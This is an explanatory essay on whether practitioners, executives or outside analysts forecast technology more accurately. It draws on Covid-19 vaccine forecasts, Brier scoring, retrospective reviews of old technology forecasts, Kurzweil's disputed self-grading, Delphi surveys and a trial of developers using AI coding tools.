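# Whether practitioners, executives or outside analysts forecast technological progress more accurately

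## Three kinds of forecaster and how a forecast is scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, what it will cost, when it will arrive or how widely people will use it. Governments and companies plan around such forecasts, but forecasters often disagree, as they did in the summer of 2020 about when a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive. Albert Bourla, chief executive of the drug company Pfizer, told TIME that US approval was feasible in October, "if we are lucky". *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that 28 vaccine specialists expected the general public to wait until September or October 2021. A panel of professional forecasters saw a 9% chance that the US would distribute doses for 25 million people by the end of March 2021, according to Bloomberg Businessweek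 (2020). The US drug regulator, the FDA (2020), authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020. Doses for 25 million people had gone out by early February 2021, and every American adult was eligible from 19 April.

The executive was early by some weeks and the other two groups were late by months, so the executive, who had something to sell, came closest on this occasion. Whether that ranking means anything depends on what each of them was forecasting and how one scores the forecasts.

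### Who makes the forecast

Practitioners, such as engineers, laboratory scientists and software developers, build, study or use the technology themselves. The 28 vaccine specialists were practitioners. Most were academics, and they had worked in the field for 25 years on average, according to the McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion*. But Pfizer's vaccine relied on messenger RNA, a method that had not yet produced an approved vaccine against an infectious disease, so long experience with vaccines did not mean experience with that method.

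An executive leads a company that develops or sells the technology, as Bourla did. An outside analyst forecasts the technology without building or selling it.

Outside analysts work in two ways. Some use judgement: they read, weigh the evidence and settle on a number. The professional forecasters in the vaccine case did this. They are superforecasters, generalists whom a firm picked for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and they used only public information, such as news reports and scientific data. Other analysts use a trend model, a formula that they fit to past measurements of cost or performance and extend forward. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a review of methods, treats the two separately. An extrapolation holds only while the forces behind the old trend keep working. A person using judgement can allow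 for a change in those forces, but brings personal bias. Many forecasts combine the two methods. The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* fed estimates from expert interviews into a mathematical model and gave even odds of a vaccine by the end of April 2021.

Practitioners and executives can draw trend lines too, and the best-known trend line in technology came from Gordon Moore, who was both. He trained as a chemist, directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, and left to co-found Intel, where he later became chief executive. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that in 1964 he drew a line through five points, each showing how many components an integrated circuit held when the cost per component was at its lowest. The line showed the number doubling every year, and he extended it to 1975 to predict 65,000 components. So the first version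 of Moore's law was a practitioner's forecast made with an outside analyst's method. When he slowed the rate in 1975 to a doubling every two years, he was at Intel and had a commercial interest in selling chips. To be fair, a record should list each forecast under the job the forecaster held at the time.

### What they forecast

*Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article that made Moore's line public, contains forecasts of capability, cost and use. Moore predicted that a single chip would hold 65,000 components and that the price of each component would fall as the number on a chip rose. He also predicted that integrated circuits would lead to "such wonders as home computers" and to automatic controls for cars. A forecast can also concern the effect on society, meaning what happens to work, health or daily life once people have the technology.

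The most important distinction is between capability, which is what a technology can do in a test, and deployment, which is how far people use it in practice. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. Xerox could build computers with a graphical interface and a mouse before its rivals did. According to the National Research Council, its managers never saw how that interface could combine with the personal computer to reshape their own document business.

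Kane and colleagues asked their specialists separately when a vaccine trial of at least 5,000 people would report results, when a vaccine would reach those at highest risk, and when one would reach the general public. Even in the vaccine case, where the gap was short, more than four months passed between the first authorisation and the day the last states opened vaccination to everyone over 16, according to ABC News' *All US adults now eligible for COVID-19 vaccines* (2021).

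Effects on society are even further removed. The superforecasters also took questions about these, and *COVID-19* (2022), a report by Good Judgment, the firm that contracts them, reviews several, including when New York's public schools would resume teaching in person and when German football would readmit spectators. The answers depended on politics and money as well as medicine. In August 2020 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, ruled out a return of fans for the time being. The superforecasters believed her, but a month later clubs were playing in front of limited crowds.

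### Scoring a date

Few technology forecasts come true in the exact year they name, so a reviewer needs a success window, the margin of error within which a forecast still counts as correct. It makes sense to scale this margin to the lead time, the interval between making a forecast and the date it refers to, because forecasting ten years ahead is harder than forecasting one. If the margin is 30% of the lead time, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 is allowed three years either way and succeeds if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made thirty years ahead is allowed nine years either way.

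Checking whether an event fell within a forecast window shows whether the forecast passed or failed, but not the direction of a miss. The signed error, which is the actual date minus the forecast date, shows the direction. It is positive if the event came later than forecast and negative if it came sooner. If we read Bourla's October as 31 October, his signed error is plus 41 days. The specialists' error is minus 135 days if we count from 1 September 2021 and take 19 April as the day the vaccine reached the public.

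Both forecasts fall outside the 30% window, even on the most favorable reading of each date. Bourla spoke 116 days ahead, which allowed him an error of 35 days, and he missed the window by six days. The specialists answered some fourteen months ahead, which allowed them a little over four months, and they missed the window by about a week. Both would have passed with a 40% window, so the share of forecasts that a study reports as having "come true" depends partly on the window its reviewers chose.

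Signed error can also mislead. Errors of plus five and minus five years average to zero, so a group can miss badly every time and still look unbiased. Evaluators therefore have to report the typical size of the error as well. The sign changes meaning for quantities other than dates. If a chip turns out faster than forecast, the error is positive and the forecaster was too pessimistic. An event that never happens has no date, so it drops out of the average, which makes optimists look more accurate than they were.

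### Scoring a probability

The superforecasters gave probabilities, which cannot be scored with a window. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the usual measure. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For an event that happens, a forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.16. The average over many questions is the Brier score, and lower is better. Saying 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone who does worse than 0.25 on yes-or-no questions would have done better to say 0.5 every time.

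Published Brier scores use one of two scales, on which the worst possible score is either 1 or 2. Brier's original method adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question compared with counting only one outcome. Good Judgment still uses the 0-to-2 scale, and classes scores below 0.1 as highly accurate and scores above 0.6 as confident and wrong.

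Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything except what they believed, and he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster states f, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. When the true chance is 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 0.7 and 0.30 if she says 1.

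A score also has to be compared with a baseline. In Brier's example, ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who had no skill but knew that frequency could have forecast 30% each time and scored a worse 0.42. The difference between the two scores measures the forecaster's skill. In a desert, where "no rain" is nearly always right, 0.19 would be a very poor score. Similarly, a group that takes on easier questions will have a better average than other groups even if it is no better at forecasting.

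Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should occur. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated over Brier's ten occasions, but their forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee a low score either. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* calculates that someone who is always 80% confident, and right 80% of the time, scores 0.32 on the longer scale. To do better, a forecaster has to give probabilities closer to 0 and 1 and still be right.

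By 2 February 2021, the federal government had distributed 52.7 million doses, enough for 26 million people at two doses each (Advisory Board, 2021). The event therefore happened two months before the deadline, and the 9% forecast gets a very bad score of (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83. One forecast cannot show poor calibration, though, since events with a 9% chance should happen about one time in eleven. The superforecasters later raised their estimate, which an essay in UnHerd puts at 70% by September and 98% by December. Those forecasts would score 0.09 and 0.0004. Bourla also revised his forecast, and by October he was saying that Pfizer could not apply before late November, according to ABC13's *Pfizer CEO says 3rd week of November earliest*. Forecasts generally get more accurate as the date approaches, so if one group's forecasts date from May and another's from July, part of the difference between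 their scores is due to timing.

Some forecasters reasonably object to scoring forecasts this way. The National Research Council judges a forecast by whether it led to better decisions, and the consultant John Vanston points out that the best forecasts often fail because somebody acted to prevent what they predicted. By contrast, the Computer History Museum calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the industry set its engineers the task of keeping up with it. An executive who can spend money to make a predicted date come true is therefore in a different position from an analyst who can only watch.

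### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the design, the team and the remaining obstacles. One who takes the outside view starts from the base rate, which is how often or how fast the thing happened in similar cases. Practitioners and executives know many details, so the inside view comes naturally to them. An outside analyst may have little except the base rate.

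The base rate for a vaccine in 2020 was discouraging. Development takes more than ten years on average, and even the hurried Ebola vaccine took five, according to the review *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine*. But the details of this case were much more hopeful. Scientists had shared the virus's genome within weeks, money was plentiful, companies were running trial phases in parallel, and most patients cleared the infection unaided, which suggested that a vaccine could teach the body to do the same. The UnHerd essay suggests that superforecasters may have anchored on peacetime averages that did not apply in a pandemic.

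The outside view can work well, but it is only as good as the set of cases the forecaster picks. When the superforecasters considered in April 2020 whether American professional baseball or football would return that summer, they looked at the money at stake, the state of the pay talks, and leagues that were restarting elsewhere, in European football and South Korean baseball. They were right from the first day and scored 0.007. Those restarts were a good comparison, whereas ordinary vaccines were a poor one for a vaccine with unlimited funding. Forecasters are always tempted to pick the cases that give the answer they already like. The National Research Council describes one remedy, in which several experts list analogies and rate their similarity to the case at hand, and an administrator then derives the forecast by a rule fixed beforehand.

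### What spoils a comparison

Much of what people believe about the three groups comes from famous quotations, which are a selected sample. According to the National Research Council, IBM lost the personal computer market and AT&T never controlled the mobile phone market because neither foresaw what the new technology would become. People in the field remember such stories but rarely collect the dull forecasts that came true, so we can learn from the stories how forecasts fail but not how often.

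Selective reporting can also make forecasters look more accurate than they are. Good Judgment's report finds that the superforecasters did well on eight of the nine questions it covers, but they had answered more than 40 questions about Covid-19, and the one about the vaccine is not among the nine. The UnHerd essay is by someone who had forecast in August 2020 that doses for 25 million Americans would be out around February 2021, which was exactly right, but people who had been confidently wrong had less reason to write essays that December. The problem is worse when forecasters score themselves. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his predictions were correct, based on his own marking, according to the futurist's blog andyhinesight.

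Some claims are too vague to score. Moore's forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 could be checked, and it came true, but his forecast of home computers had no date or number, so it could never be marked wrong. Reviewers of old forecasts have to decide what such claims meant before they can score them. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) measured how much interpretation each forecast needed. Even carefully worded questions can be ambiguous. The superforecasters were asked about "FDA-approved" vaccines, but in December the agency issued an emergency authorisation.

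The groups also rarely answer the same question, which undermines the comparison in the opening case. Bourla was talking about approval, the superforecasters about doses for 25 million people, and the specialists about a vaccine for the general public, and these three events happened months apart. Bourla also gave a date that was possible with luck, while the specialists gave a best estimate. They had separately given their soonest date, which would have been fairer to compare with his. Even Pharma Manufacturing's *Pfizer, BioNTech CEOs diverge on COVID-19 vax timeline* (2020), a report of two executives disagreeing about one vaccine, compares forecasts that could both have been true. Bourla hoped for approval as early as October, and his partner expected to be ready to apply by the end of the year.

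The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides a clean test by comparing specialists and superforecasters on identical questions about AI. Kane and colleagues ran another by putting the vaccine questions to both specialists and 1,015 ordinary Americans. The public's median date for general availability was August 2021, slightly nearer the truth than the specialists' answer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

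## What reviews of past technology forecasts found

Most of the evidence on past technology forecasts comes from researchers who listed the predictions in old books and reports and checked each one against what happened. Each reviewer has to choose which documents to read and what counts as a success, and those choices can change the results a lot. Different reviewers have given Ray Kurzweil's predictions accuracy scores from 7% to 86%.

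### Whether expertise helped

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years about new technologies and their effects with the outcomes, and examined whether experts were more accurate. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field was not related to it.

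Wise also found that people who predicted no change were about as accurate as people who predicted change, and that predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

This is weaker evidence against practitioners than it seems. If predictions are vague, a reviewer has to mark some of them almost at random, which hides real differences between groups. Predictions "in the process of fulfilment" also received credit, so the result is little evidence of whether experts were better at predicting dates.

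### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Both were outside analysts who relied on judgement. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) revisited the list after the century had ended.

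He asked eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds in various sciences to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and 4 and 5 meant wrong to differing degrees. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). The best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. Among the worst were human hibernation, which appears on the list twice, and nuclear explosives for mining.

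Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, while no other field got above 50%. He attributes this to trends that people could already see in 1967, when computing and communication were getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and that later continued. So Kahn and Wiener did best where they could rely on a measurable trend, even though they were not fitting formulas. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, though nothing in their data explained why.

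Given this split, one group can score higher than another just because more of its forecasts are on easier questions. Suppose two groups are equally skilled, and each gets 80% right on computers and 40% right on everything else. If half of the first group's forecasts are about computers but only a tenth of the second group's are, the first will score 60% and the second 44%.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. The book does say that it is not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser takes that disclaimer to cover its broad scenarios and not the list. His evidence is a second, shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which the book describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83%, so the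 main list must have been above that. If they put 90% on every item and 45% came true, their Brier score would be about 0.45 on the scale where 1 is worst, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

It is harder to say whether 45% is a good hit rate. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled other experts on the same list in 1967, so we don't know how obvious the successes were. Many items were also ambiguous, and the judges disagreed most about forecasts that almost any outcome could satisfy, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

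### Trend lines against expert panels

Unlike the reviews discussed so far, Fye and colleagues had groups of forecasts made by different methods to compare. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast and found that only two, method and lead time, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones, both using the 30% window.

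Experts did better on one measure, the share of forecast events that eventually happened, at whatever date. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. This is plausible because an engineer may know that a device is physically possible and that people will want it, but have no good way to guess how long the work will take. A formula that extends a cost curve easily produces a date, but only for something that people already measure. Experts can raise the share of their forecasts that come true by forecasting only likely events, so a high share does not prove foresight.

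The same company, by then called Bryce Space and Technology, later ran a bigger review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. All looked at least ten years ahead, and they covered technology, population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources. Her team could check 435 of them, and she used the same 30% window. The table gives her results for the five methods with more than a handful of forecasts. The last column is calculated from her counts of events that had happened by the time of the review, excluding 12 extreme misses that she removed from her statistical tests.

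| Method | Forecasts checked | Documents | Right within the window | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 3 | 48% | 67% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 1 | 41% | 69% |
| Models linking several quantities | 109 | 5 | 38% | 59% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 4 | 30% | 50% |
| Expert sourcing | 61 | 2 | 16% | 33% |

Trend analysis beat expert opinion by three to one, and Mullins calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 tries. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single document, the *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer wrote for the research organisation RAND in 1964, so the comparison is largely between that report and three trend-based documents. The one-in-10,000 figure depends on the 61 forecasts being separate attempts, whereas forecasts from one exercise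 share their panels, their questions and the mood of the year, and can all go wrong together.

That report was also unusual in that about a quarter of its forecasts looked more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. Without them, the experts' success rate would be about 22%. Some of the other forecasts are hard to interpret. The report predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. It also predicted general immunisation against viral and bacterial diseases by 2000, although vaccines against particular diseases had already existed for decades. Mullins notes that her researchers assumed they had misread such forecasts, but her list of extreme misses still includes a 1964 expert forecast for 1984 with an actual date of 1942, an error of 42 years. The panel surely had a more advanced weapon than the bazooka in mind.

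Half of the 38 successful trend forecasts came from one NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, where 19 of 28 forecasts were right. The other trend forecasts, mostly United Nations projections of urban and rural population, were right in 19 of 52 cases, or 37%, about the same rate as the models. The focus on population accounts for little of the gap, since population forecasts succeeded 41% of the time and technology forecasts 37%.

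NASA's case also shows that a forecast's method is a poor guide to who made it. NASA builds and flies spacecraft, so its forecast belongs with the practitioners', even though we associate its method with outside analysts. Reading the table as "analysts beat practitioners" puts NASA in the wrong group.

The last column of the table doesn't fit the earlier conclusion that experts are best at predicting whether an event will happen. In this sample they were the worst. Two-thirds of the events in the trend forecasts eventually happened, against one-third of those in the expert forecasts. The same company did both reviews with much the same rules, so the disagreement probably comes from the documents reviewed. The safest reading is that the reviews don't settle whether experts can predict which events will happen. Both reviews did find that trend methods were better on dates. Among events that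 happened, the trend forecasts missed by 5.4 years on average and the expert forecasts by 10. The experts' misses were mostly too pessimistic, with events arriving six years sooner than forecast on average. The bazooka problem may explain some of that pessimism.

Mullins also reports that every method beat an uninformed guess, but her numbers do not support this for the expert forecasts. She puts the success rate of a random guess at 21%, and the experts' rate was 17% after she removed the extreme misses. Her test found that the experts were not significantly worse than guessing, which does not show that they were better.

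The two reviews also disagree about the effect of lead time. Mullins found no decline as lead times grew, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those between 11 and 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. She had no short forecasts to compare with, so this doesn't refute the other review's drop from 38% to 14%. Her results do suggest that beyond ten years, another decade of lead time hardly lowers the success rate, at least when the window for success widens along with the lead time.

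Mullins cites a study by Carbone and colleagues (1983) in which quantitative forecasts became less accurate after experts reviewed and modified them. This result is discouraging for the common suggestion to combine the two methods by letting experts correct the formula.

### A better score under a kinder rule

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reviewed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Under the rules of the earlier reviews, forecasts made 20 to 30 years ahead had mostly failed.

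Kott and Perconti took their 81 statements from a magazine article, a report from a defence think tank, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of a project by Army officers, and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists marked the statements separately, each covering only subjects they knew. They could give partial credit on a scale from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing mark rather than an average, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

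Some of the difference in results comes from what counted as success. A forecast was entirely true if, in 2020 or earlier, any technologically developed country had tested a working system, put it on sale or fielded it experimentally. This criterion measures capability rather than deployment, which is reasonable for weapons because armies often wait for a war before they buy. It also means that a forecast could not be marked wrong for being too pessimistic. For example, if a 1995 forecast said armies would have robot scouts by 2020 and the first one worked in 2005, the forecast would be a success under this criterion but a failure under the 30% window, which opens in the middle of 2012.

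Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to assess. Where an author had written that something was possible if research went well, they turned it into a plain claim that it would exist by 2020. The first step probably made the forecasts easier to satisfy and the second made them harder. The markers were also judging the usefulness of a kind of forecasting that their own employer depends on. None of this makes the result wrong, but it can't be compared directly with the 14% and 48% figures because it doesn't measure the same thing.

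As in the other reviews, accuracy depended heavily on the subject of the forecast. It differed sharply between information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, and technologies that act physically, such as guns and armour.

Kott and Perconti also describe a small exercise with a better design than most. In 1981 researchers listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Because half the predictions were negative, we can compare this result with guessing. Someone tossing a coin would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. So the forecasters probably had some skill, though 18 predictions are too few to say how much.

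### The dispute over Kurzweil

The choice of scoring rule matters most when forecasters grade their own forecasts. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes the world of 2009 in detail. He extends exponential trends in computing and then reasons out what the cheaper, faster machines will make possible. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He marked 115 of them entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. He marked only three "wrong".

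Kurzweil's defence of individual marks shows how he reached his result. He had predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards. Laptops still had them in 2009, but he counts music players, cameras and phones as portable computers, and most of those did not. As evidence for his prediction that computers would be embedded in clothing and jewellery, he cites music players clipped to a sleeve or worn as a pin. His "essentially correct" category covers predictions that he expected to come true within a few years, because he argues that the book's forecasts were for decades rather than single years. He also complains, fairly, that his critics tend to pick out a few misses and ignore the rest.

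Outside graders gave Kurzweil's predictions much lower marks. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, divided the same material into 172 predictions and recruited volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine who answered his call graded 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers graded 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Armstrong concludes that Kurzweil cannot claim to be right more than half the time, but that even 30% is far better than chance for predictions this specific.

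Even the number of predictions in the book is in dispute. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier round of self-marking in which he counted 108, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. The total is therefore 108, 147 or 172, depending on how the book's sentences are split up, and this affects the score. One of the volunteers who graded for Armstrong noticed that Kurzweil had predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel, which was false, and then that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was true. The pair scores 50% if counted as two predictions but is wrong if counted as one.

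The lowest score, 7%, comes from a blogger who had worked at Google. He judged predictions exactly as written and found four of 59 correct. The gap between 7% and 86% is partly due to strictness, but the two scores also cover different sets of predictions. The 59 came from a Wikipedia list that draws on several of Kurzweil's books and covers dates from 1985 onwards, while the 86% refers to one book and one year. The volunteers' 30–42% is the better figure for the 1999 book, because there were many markers and they had not made the predictions themselves.

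Kurzweil is not the only forecaster to grade his own forecasts generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, a futurist reviews his own firm's 1990s forecasts about 2025 and judges 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. The combined 88% is about twice the score independent reviewers gave Kahn and Wiener.

The blogger also scored other well-known futurists and found nobody above 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku, who had interviewed more than 150 scientists for his book, scored 3%. People inside the industry did much better. The programmer Steve Yegge, who has worked at Amazon and Google, made nine checkable predictions in 2004, mostly about the following five to ten years, and was right on about half of them. Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives predicted in 1990s memos that the web browser would become a platform as important as Windows. The memos gave no dates,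 so they have no score, but the blogger judged their overall picture to be as accurate as Yegge's and much more ambitious. In his view, the futurists had only a superficial knowledge of their subjects, while the insiders understood how the parts worked.

This looks like the opposite of what Wise found, and the selection of people may explain it. The futurists came from someone else's list. When they all did badly, the blogger added people he remembered as having been right, which he warns may have biased the result. Insiders chosen this way will often turn out to have been right. He also gives a counterexample in Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft when the iPhone appeared. Ballmer had information as good as Gates's a decade earlier, but he said there was no chance that the phone would win a significant share of the market.

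### Whose forecasts the reviews cover

Of these reviewers, only Wise set out to compare forecasters by occupation. Mullins recorded each forecast's method, lead time, subject, publication type, region of origin and region covered, but not the forecaster's job. Publication type is the closest substitute, but it doesn't show which forecasts came from executives. Ten of her 16 documents came from governments or international bodies, and one came from a strategic analysis firm, Kahn's Hudson Institute. She classes the other five as coming from industry organisations, but these include RAND and the Club of Rome, neither of which sells technology.

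The reviews provide fairly firm evidence that extending a measured trend gives more accurate dates than asking a panel. The evidence about practitioners is weaker, because the only large test of expertise used predictions from before 1940. The reviews contain almost no evidence about executives, partly because companies have every reason to keep their real expectations private, while governments and think tanks publish reports that a reviewer can find thirty years later. The Microsoft memos became public only because of the legal case against the company.

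## Practitioners: what hands-on experience adds and how it misleads

We can learn more about practitioners from surveys and experiments since the 1990s than from predictions made before 1940, and these studies are easier to interpret once we know how practitioners estimate dates.

### From known obstacles to a date

Suppose someone asks a battery engineer when her laboratory's new cell will survive 1,000 charges, and she takes the inside view, forecasting from the details of her own project. The cell now fails after 600 charges because a layer inside it cracks, and she has some ideas for preventing the cracks. A year ago it lasted 400 charges, so at that pace it needs two more years. But each new design takes two months to build and four months to test, and she thinks three designs will be enough. She trusts this plan more than the past pace, so she answers "eighteen months".

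Practitioners have much information that outsiders lack. They know which designs failed, while laboratories seldom publish their failures. They can tell a problem that only needs more hours from one that nobody knows how to solve. They also see test results months before outsiders read about them.

Expertise helps people predict some results. For *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (2026), Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the outcome of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate. Their predictions improved when they tried harder or reasoned in a structured way, but were still much worse than the economists'. But economists have seen the results of many similar experiments, whereas vaccine specialists in 2020 had no approved messenger RNA vaccine to learn from.

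The engineer's method also tends to produce two opposite errors. The first is that the plan makes her too optimistic about her own project. If each of her three rounds has an 80% chance of finishing on time, and delays in one round don't affect the others, the chance that all three finish on time is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With six rounds it falls to 26%. The 51% figure is also right only if three designs are enough, and there may be a fourth problem that she hasn't met yet and so can't put in the schedule.

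Her knowledge of obstacles can make her too doubtful about work done elsewhere. If a rival announces a cell with a different chemistry, she will think of the cracking layer, which the rival's cell may not have. She also can't see the rival's unpublished successes. The vaccine specialists may have made this mistake, or they may have relied on how long vaccines usually take. There is much less evidence that practitioners are too doubtful than that they are too optimistic.

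### Optimism in the Delphi surveys

Governments have often used Delphi surveys to get forecasts from practitioners. These are repeated anonymous surveys in which experts see the group's answers and may then revise their own. Austria ran a large one between 1996 and 1998. According to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight*, about 250 experts sat on its panels and around 3,200 answered its surveys, with a standard horizon of 15 years. The technology part covered seven fields, including new materials, medical technology, transport and environmentally sound building (Austrian Academy of Sciences, *Technologie*). The organisers wanted to find market niches that Austria could dominate, and according to Tichy's *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* (2001), they based the exercise on the people who were developing the technologies.

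Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used this survey and a German one from 1993 to examine whether such exercises should rely on top experts alone. He concluded that respondents' ratings of their own expertise were a sound way to identify experts, but he also found that people who rated themselves higher were more optimistic. Top-rated experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, particularly about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was, and whether their country could lead in exploiting it commercially.

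These results show how optimistic each group was, not how accurate. Tichy was writing in 2002, and the Austrian survey looked ahead to about 2013, so for most of its topics nobody could yet know who was right. If top experts expect a technology in 2008 and less expert respondents expect it in 2012, the top experts could still be right, and their dates might be earlier because they know about progress that others haven't heard of.

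Tichy instead blames experts' involvement in their fields and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and spread it. Two of his findings support this. If knowledge alone explained the gap, top experts in business and in universities would be about equally optimistic, but they were not. The gap was also wider for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. When a technology is hardly new, most of the remaining work is getting people to adopt it, and technical experts have no special knowledge of that. The difference between business and university experts could still partly reflect knowledge, though, because business experts may know about company plans that academics never see. Some of them may also have been managers, so this finding could be partly about executives. Investigators' forecasts of their own drug trials, covered in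 a later section, are a more direct test because they can be checked against the trials' results.

Delphi surveys show respondents the group's answers, which is supposed to bring their views closer together. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* (2001), which used a 1998 German Delphi survey of more than 1,000 topics in 12 fields, found that the more expertise respondents had, the less willing they were to join the average view. In most fields, people with little expertise were also less likely to answer the second round. The share of top experts in the panel therefore grows from one round to the next, and they are the people least likely to change their answers. If Tichy is right about their optimism, the final forecast will be too optimistic as well. He recommends mixing experts of different grades and employers, and he still prefers a Delphi survey to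 a small panel of specialists.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The Delphi surveys asked about events many years away. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead asked software developers about their own work in the coming weeks and then measured what happened. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 contributions, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

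The developers listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Each developer forecast how long their tasks would take with and without AI tools, and then a simulated coin flip decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed. When it was, the developers could use any tool they liked. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

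Becker and colleagues also asked two groups of experts to predict the result. The economists were mostly academics and doctoral students, so they were outside analysts. The machine-learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities, so many were practitioners who built or studied the technology that the developers used. Both groups received a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50, with the payment falling as the squared error of their forecast rose. The table shows what each group expected.

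| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 119 minutes |

All three groups were wrong about the direction of the effect. The developers came closest, with an error of 43 percentage points, compared with 57 for the machine-learning experts and 58 for the economists. Knowing the projects may have made the developers more cautious, but the groups' errors differed by at most 15 points, much less than the error they all made. An economist who predicted a 39% cut would have earned about $18 of the possible $50.

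The evidence that the developers were too optimistic is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise because the study had so few developers, and METR gives a 95% range of 2% to 39% longer. But even if tasks took only 2% longer with AI, the developers' forecast of a 24% cut in time was wrong by 26 percentage points.

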